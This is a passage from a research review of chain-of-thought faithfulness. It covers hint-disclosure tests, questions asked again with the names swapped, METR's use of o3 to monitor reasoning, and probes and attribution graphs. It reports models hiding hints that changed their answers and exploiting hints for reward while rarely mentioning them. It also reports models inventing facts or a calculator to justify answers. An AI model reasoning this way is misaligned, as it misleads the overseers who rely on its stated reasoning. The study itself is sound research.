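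*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of hints that models disclosed ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure also varied by kind of hint. Models disclosed only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9% of those that gave someone's opinion.

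The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a single disclosure rate shows little about a model in general.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

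Training may explain some of the omissions, because a model rewarded for correct final answers gets no extra reward for reporting what influenced it. Two results suggest that models do not report everything they detect. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. Young cites another, by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can report harmful hints can presumably detect helpful ones too, and may omit them because they need no discussion.

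Sometimes the reasoning is false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question when they had demonstrably used one.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Researchers can mistake a chance change in a model's answer for the effect of a hint. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and got 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the right answers, a researcher could have counted all 16 as unacknowledged use of a hint.

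Chen, Benton and colleagues adjusted their figures for guessing, but METR notes that they assumed the model guesses evenly among all the options. A model that has ruled out two of four options will guess the right one half the time, so the published disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test, with open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly and hints that point to a wrong answer the model is unlikely to give by chance.

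Even when a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning may also have influenced it. A model told that a professor favours option B might write three arguments for B and then choose B because of them. The hint would then have affected the answer through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the usual test wrongly counts an incomplete account as an unfaithful one.

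One study gave hints to three small models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When the study replaced this reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed again in many set-ups, and 60% did in one. In those cases, the models had needed the text even though it left out the hint. A further analysis separated a hint's effect through the reasoning from its effect outside it, and found that reasoning can carry some of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint.

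Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. This argument is weaker than the one from the dots. If a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses, at least one of 16 responses will mention it about 89% of the time, but someone who reads a single response will usually see no mention. For hints in mock data or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made hardly any difference.

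Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have influenced the answer, but it misleads readers about why the model chose that answer. Someone who read the three arguments for B would not know that the model would have argued for another option without the professor's hint.

### Yes to both questions

Ordinary questions rarely contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in plain factual questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one book is longer than another, and then asked again with the names swapped. If a model answers "yes" both times, at least one answer must be wrong.

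One pair compares two novels, Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question ten times, and typical responses went like this:

1. Asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer, the model wrote that it has about 800 pages and *House of Leaves* about 700. Since 800 is more than 700, it answered "yes".
2. Asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it again gave that book about 700 pages but gave *The Great Hunt* only about 600. Since 700 is more than 600, it answered "yes".

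*House of Leaves* is the longer book, so the first answer is false. The model compared the two page counts correctly both times, and neither response looks odd by itself. Only the page count for *The Great Hunt* changed, and each time it supported the answer "yes". The model gave the book more than 800 pages in 7 of the 10 responses to the first question, and about 600 in all 10 responses to the second.

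Another pair of questions involves a fact that the model didn't know. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, whether the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25. When they swapped the films in the question, it answered "yes" 23 times out of 25. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but it placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year to fit its answer, in years such as 1990 or 2013. Asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* with reasoning off, it said it had no specific information. With reasoning on, it gave dates between 1987 and 2013.

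In other pairs, the reasoning keeps the same facts but changes the argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that India's Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually also answered "no", reasoning that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Sometimes the reasoning was right until the last step. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out which of two places in Syria was further south and then gave the opposite answer.

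### Chance and ambiguous questions

The full test has 4,834 pairs about films, books, historical figures, places and newspaper articles, mostly obscure ones. Models answered every question ten times, after a prompt to think step by step. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same.
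- Over all questions of that type, such as which book is longer, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode off | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04 |
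| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |

The three conditions make chance a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. If every answer were a coin toss, at least 15 of the 20 answers would match the model's lean in about 2% of pairs. Most models in the table have rates near or below that level. Many of the answers aren't guesses, so chance should produce fewer cases than that, but the lowest rates needed a further check.

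Arcuschin and colleagues took the unfaithful pairs from eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness and collected 100 responses to each question. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the conditions for unfaithfulness, so roughly a quarter of the original cases were probably flukes. Changing the randomness of GPT-4o mini's sampling barely affected its rate of unfaithful pairs, which stayed between 12.7% and 13.7%.

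Ambiguous questions are a more serious problem for the lowest figures. Earlier versions of the test gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. One researcher labelled a sample of the remaining pairs and judged 2% to be ambiguous. That could account for a good part of a rate below 1%, but it can't plausibly explain GPT-4o mini's 13.49%. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said both that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida, but two editions of Wikipedia disagree about Mérida's area, giving it as 27 and 59 square kilometres.

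Claude had more unfaithful pairs when it could reason for longer, with about 12 at a limit of 64,000 tokens and 2 at a limit of 1,024. At the lower limit, it gave at least one response without a clear "yes" or "no" to 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% at the higher limit. Arcuschin and colleagues read the responses and found that, when reasoning for longer, Claude sometimes made up reasons for an answer it had declined to give after shorter reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models were more willing to answer when they used more reasoning effort, but 12 pairs are too few to add much to their evidence.

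### Which came first, the page count or the "yes"?

Arcuschin and colleagues believe that models favour one answer on certain types of question and then write a justification that fits. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, but they don't claim to have proved it. The wording of the question might instead affect what the model recalls. Asking whether *The Great Hunt* is longer could make the model more likely to write a high page count, and it would then answer "yes" because of that number. The reasoning would then be false but faithful in one respect, as when a model misremembers a pear's density and concludes that the pear sinks.

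Different recall can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of each model's unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed, and the explanation is most uncertain for these pairs. An editing experiment like those of Lanham and colleagues could test whether the stated facts affected the answer. If someone changed 800 pages to 600 in the first response and the model still answered "yes", the page count couldn't have been the reason. Probes of a model's internal activity are another way to check whether the model leans toward an answer before it writes anything.

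Either way, the text leaves out that the order of the names affected the answer. A reader could discover this only by asking the question again with the names swapped, which is easy to do for any factual comparison. Hint tests look for one planted cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a wider search for natural cases in Qwen3 8B. In some of them, the reasoning contained no false explanation but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

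### An explanation or a scratchpad

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation of how a model reached its answer. They require an explanation to be logically sound, to affect the answer, and to include everything relevant that affected it. They doubt that written reasoning can reliably meet these requirements, because a transformer carries out many calculations in parallel and a text can describe only one line of argument at a time. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers on chain-of-thought methods treat it as a way of interpreting models, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. They accept the use of written reasoning but want further checks before anyone trusts it as an explanation.

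METR accepts that reasoning can be unfaithful but disputes how much this matters. It compares the written reasoning to a scratchpad. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the intermediate results have to appear in the text in some form, so a reader should be able to see the work. The hints METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything.

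To test what written reasoning leaves out, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen3 model maths problems they couldn't solve and clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. The models could use some of the clues only by reasoning in writing. Among 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

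That standard is fairly generous, though. In one of METR's illustrations, a model works through the sum in the clue but claims to have seen it in a dream, and this counts as faithful because the steps are visible. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues. METR's prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, because otherwise they mostly ignored them.

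METR's most practical result doesn't depend on this definition. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. It did nearly as well on the simplest clues, where the reasoning was often unfaithful. But clue use is easy to spot when a model suddenly answers a maths problem far beyond its ability, and a factual error such as a wrong page count gives no such signal.

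The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues ask whether the written reasoning is a complete account of the computation, while METR asks whether it contains enough to detect a particular behaviour. METR itself warns that the reasoning may be quite unfaithful when the behaviour is simple. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that other methods of explaining models have similar problems and produce less expressive explanations.

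METR's argument applies well to some multi-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues' models could give the birthplace of an invented person's spouse only after writing the spouse's name, so the written name was very probably part of how they got the answer. The argument applies poorly to questions like who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model that can recall Michio Sugeno's name directly has no intermediate result to write down, and what it writes about his career may have had nothing to do with the answer.

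Some single-hop facts fall in between, because the model recalls them only when it reasons. METR's argument doesn't apply to these either. It depends on the model needing the text to store intermediate results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got much of the benefit on such questions from "Let me think." repeated many times. The model needed some text, but the text didn't have to describe how it found the fact.

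Written reasoning can still show doubts that the answer leaves out. In 32% of the responses about *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude's reasoning expressed uncertainty about the dates, but none of its final answers did. In the other 68%, the reasoning gave a date for the film with no sign of doubt, although the model had not learned when it came out. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for confirming good ones.

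## Measurements inside the model

Arcuschin and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" because it had written a high page count for *The Great Hunt*, or wrote the high page count because it was already likely to answer "yes". More text from the model wouldn't settle this, but its activations might. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, or change them and see what the model writes next.

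### A two-hop question without written steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used activations to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active in only a few contexts, and people can often label it, for example as "Texas", by reading the texts that activate it. For each prompt, the researchers worked backwards from the output and drew a graph of which features had strengthened or weakened which others.

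The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened groups of features in Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt doesn't mention California, so this is good evidence that the model reached its answer through an intermediate step it never wrote down. The graph also contains a shortcut,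 in which the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly.

Balesni and colleagues' models couldn't combine two invented facts without written reasoning when they had learned the facts separately, but could when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Dallas, Texas and Austin must appear together in a great many documents, so the two results are compatible. A model may not need written reasoning to answer a two-step question about well-known facts like these.

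### Familiar names and invented papers

The same method gives a possible reason models make things up. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph contains a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

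This mechanism can go wrong when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Several "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

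The model thus seems to have used a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question. If writing about a person strengthens the same features, it might explain why some models answer more readily after longer reasoning. These prompts involved no written reasoning, so they didn't test whether it has that effect.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from two results that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have a clear effect.

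### Three calculations

They also compared Claude's written steps with its internal computation in three maths problems:

- One problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the graph shows it working out the square root of 64, as the text implies.
- Another required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess.
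- In the third, the model again needed the cosine of 23423 and then had to multiply it by 5, but the prompt added that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5, and it wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The cosine is actually about 0.76, if the angle is in radians.)

When the researchers changed the suggested answer in the third problem, the written steps always led to the new suggestion. But when they made a similar suggestion in the square root problem, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64. This comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment because it doesn't depend on the replacement model. Suppressing the features for the suggested 4, or for dividing by 5, also moved the model away from 0.8.

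The third case resembles the example about *The Great Hunt*, where the page count changed to fit the answer. The third case shows that a model can choose a number to fit a conclusion, but it doesn't show that Gemini did so. The graph doesn't show why Claude used the hint at all, because the method doesn't trace what determines which earlier tokens a model uses.

In a simpler test, the model added 36 and 59 and correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described carrying the 1. According to the graph, the model had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. It gave its explanation after the answer, so this isn't a chain of thought, but the discrepancy suggests that models learn to describe a calculation separately from learning to do it.

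Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they report only successful cases. These cases therefore show that the mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

### Right answers after wrong chains

Attribution is a cheaper way to trace an answer. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to each earlier token, using the original model and no labelled features. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, used it to find out whether an answer draws on the reasoning or directly on the question. If $S(x,y)$ is the estimated effect of token $x$ on token $y$, scaled so that the largest effect is 1 and negative effects count as 0, the link between two pieces of text $X$ and $Y$ is the average over all pairs of tokens:

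$$\text{AAE}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y} S(x,y)$$

One study used logic puzzles in which the question supplies a list of facts and rules. In one example, the correct reasoning needs the statements "Gary is quiet" and "All round, quiet things are not blue". The model's reasoning contained neither, but its answer was still right. Across many such cases, the missing statements had weak links to the reasoning but unusually strong links to the answer. The model had apparently taken them straight from the question when it answered.

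To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues read 50 chains from Llama 2 13B for each of six tests. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of answer options in each test.

| Test | Wrong chains | Followed by a right answer | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 47 | 7 | 9.4 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 19 | 0 | 6.3 |
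| WinoGrande (common sense) | 27 | 6 | 13.5 |
| ProntoQA (logic) | 27 | 19 | 13.5 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 32 | 23 | 10.7 |

After writing a wrong chain, the model answered correctly more often than chance only on the two logic tests. On the other tests, a wrong chain usually led to a wrong answer, so the model seems to have relied on its written reasoning there.

Li and colleagues then put the statements most strongly linked to the answer back into the prompt as hints, had the model reason again, and filtered the new chains. On short ProofWriter puzzles, this raised Llama's accuracy from 69% to 85%, but randomly chosen hints gave 89%, so the gain there can't have come from finding the right statements. On short ProntoQA puzzles, the chosen hints gave 92%, compared with 86% for random ones. Each result comes from only 100 puzzles. Deleting the statement about Gary and checking whether the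 answer changes would be a more direct test than attribution.

The prompt for a closed-book question doesn't contain the fact needed to answer it, and attribution to earlier tokens can't trace a fact to the model's weights. Something similar could still happen, with a model recalling the right birthplace after writing several false statements about the person.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, counted active neurons as a cruder measure of how much stored knowledge a model uses. They found that reasoning prompts activated more neurons in the final layers than direct prompts did. They interpret this as "more extensive knowledge retrieval", but counting neurons doesn't show what the neurons are doing. The study used only 50 questions from each test, and many of them were about maths or symbols.

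### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe can read the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on four kinds of yes/no question with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately for responses that ended in "yes" and in "no", and took the difference:

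$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the closer the direction of a new set of activations is to $w$. The models had to choose A or B, and the researchers shuffled which letter meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

The table shows their results averaged over the five models. AUROC measures how well the probe separates "yes" responses from "no" responses, and guessing would score 50%.

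| Question | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUROC before reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 | 91.0 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 9.7 | 74.8 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reach their answers before reasoning, except on logic questions, where they work them out as they write. The sports questions, which depend on knowing who plays what, fit this conclusion less well. The probe could usually predict the answer beforehand, with an AUROC of 91%, but reasoning helped about as much as it did with logic. Evidently, reasoning can still change a fair number of answers when the probe predicts this well.

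The researchers also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning, by adding a multiple of $w$ at every token. This often changed the answer and worked better than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model that had reasoned correctly about a sports sentence instead wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model wrote only true statements but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Neither kind of push had much effect on a reasoning model.

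*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models that choose whether to use an outside tool. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Shifting the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. These experiments show that an internal leaning can produce false supporting facts, but not how often this happens when nobody interferes with the model.

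### Easy recall and hard problems

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, as they worked through multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The program stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
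- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or reported that it didn't indicate one yet.

On MMLU, where most questions mainly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, all three methods started near the 25% accuracy expected from guessing and improved as the reasoning went on. The models apparently needed their reasoning for the hard questions but often not for the easy ones. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

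The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose during the reasoning, with 0 meaning they rose at the same rate. The difference was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.44 and 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b.

They call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer is already readable. The word is rather loaded, since a teacher who can answer a question immediately may still explain the steps first, and the explanation can be accurate. The result fits the small gains from reasoning on MMLU in Sprague and colleagues' tests, because a model that can already answer has little to gain.

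On MMLU, the probe could read the answer only later in the reasoning for smaller DeepSeek models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have more of the facts in their weights.

The probes also help explain phrases such as "But wait", which Wang, Zheng and colleagues found in reasoning that turned right answers into wrong ones. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. However, they didn't consistently occur at the same point as the shifts.

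### Information a model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes as testing whether information is present, whether or not the model uses it. For example, Cox and colleagues' probe predicted the largest Qwen model's final answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. Yet the model got 87.0% right with reasoning and only 75.2% when it had to answer directly. The direct prompt was slightly different, because its examples contained no reasoning, but the model probably had information about the answer that it couldn't use without writing.

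Probe results can also be ambiguous. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes signs of the final answer from signs of what the model is about to write. If a model is about to write "option B seems plausible", a probe might read B from its activations even if the model later chooses C. The same paper cites a study in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end, so whether an answer is readable early may depend on the task and the kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues had to use a probe that combines many tokens because simple single-token probes did little better than chance.

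Most of these probes choose among two or four fixed answers. A model can often guess the right answer from four options, and a probe can then detect that guess early. Open questions have no fixed options, so the MMLU results may not apply to open questions where reasoning helps the model recall stored facts.

Copying activations from one run of a model to another tests whether the model can use the information in them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took activations from single tokens of a model's written reasoning and inserted them while the same model answered directly. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In those cases, the activations from one token were enough for the model to answer without the written steps.
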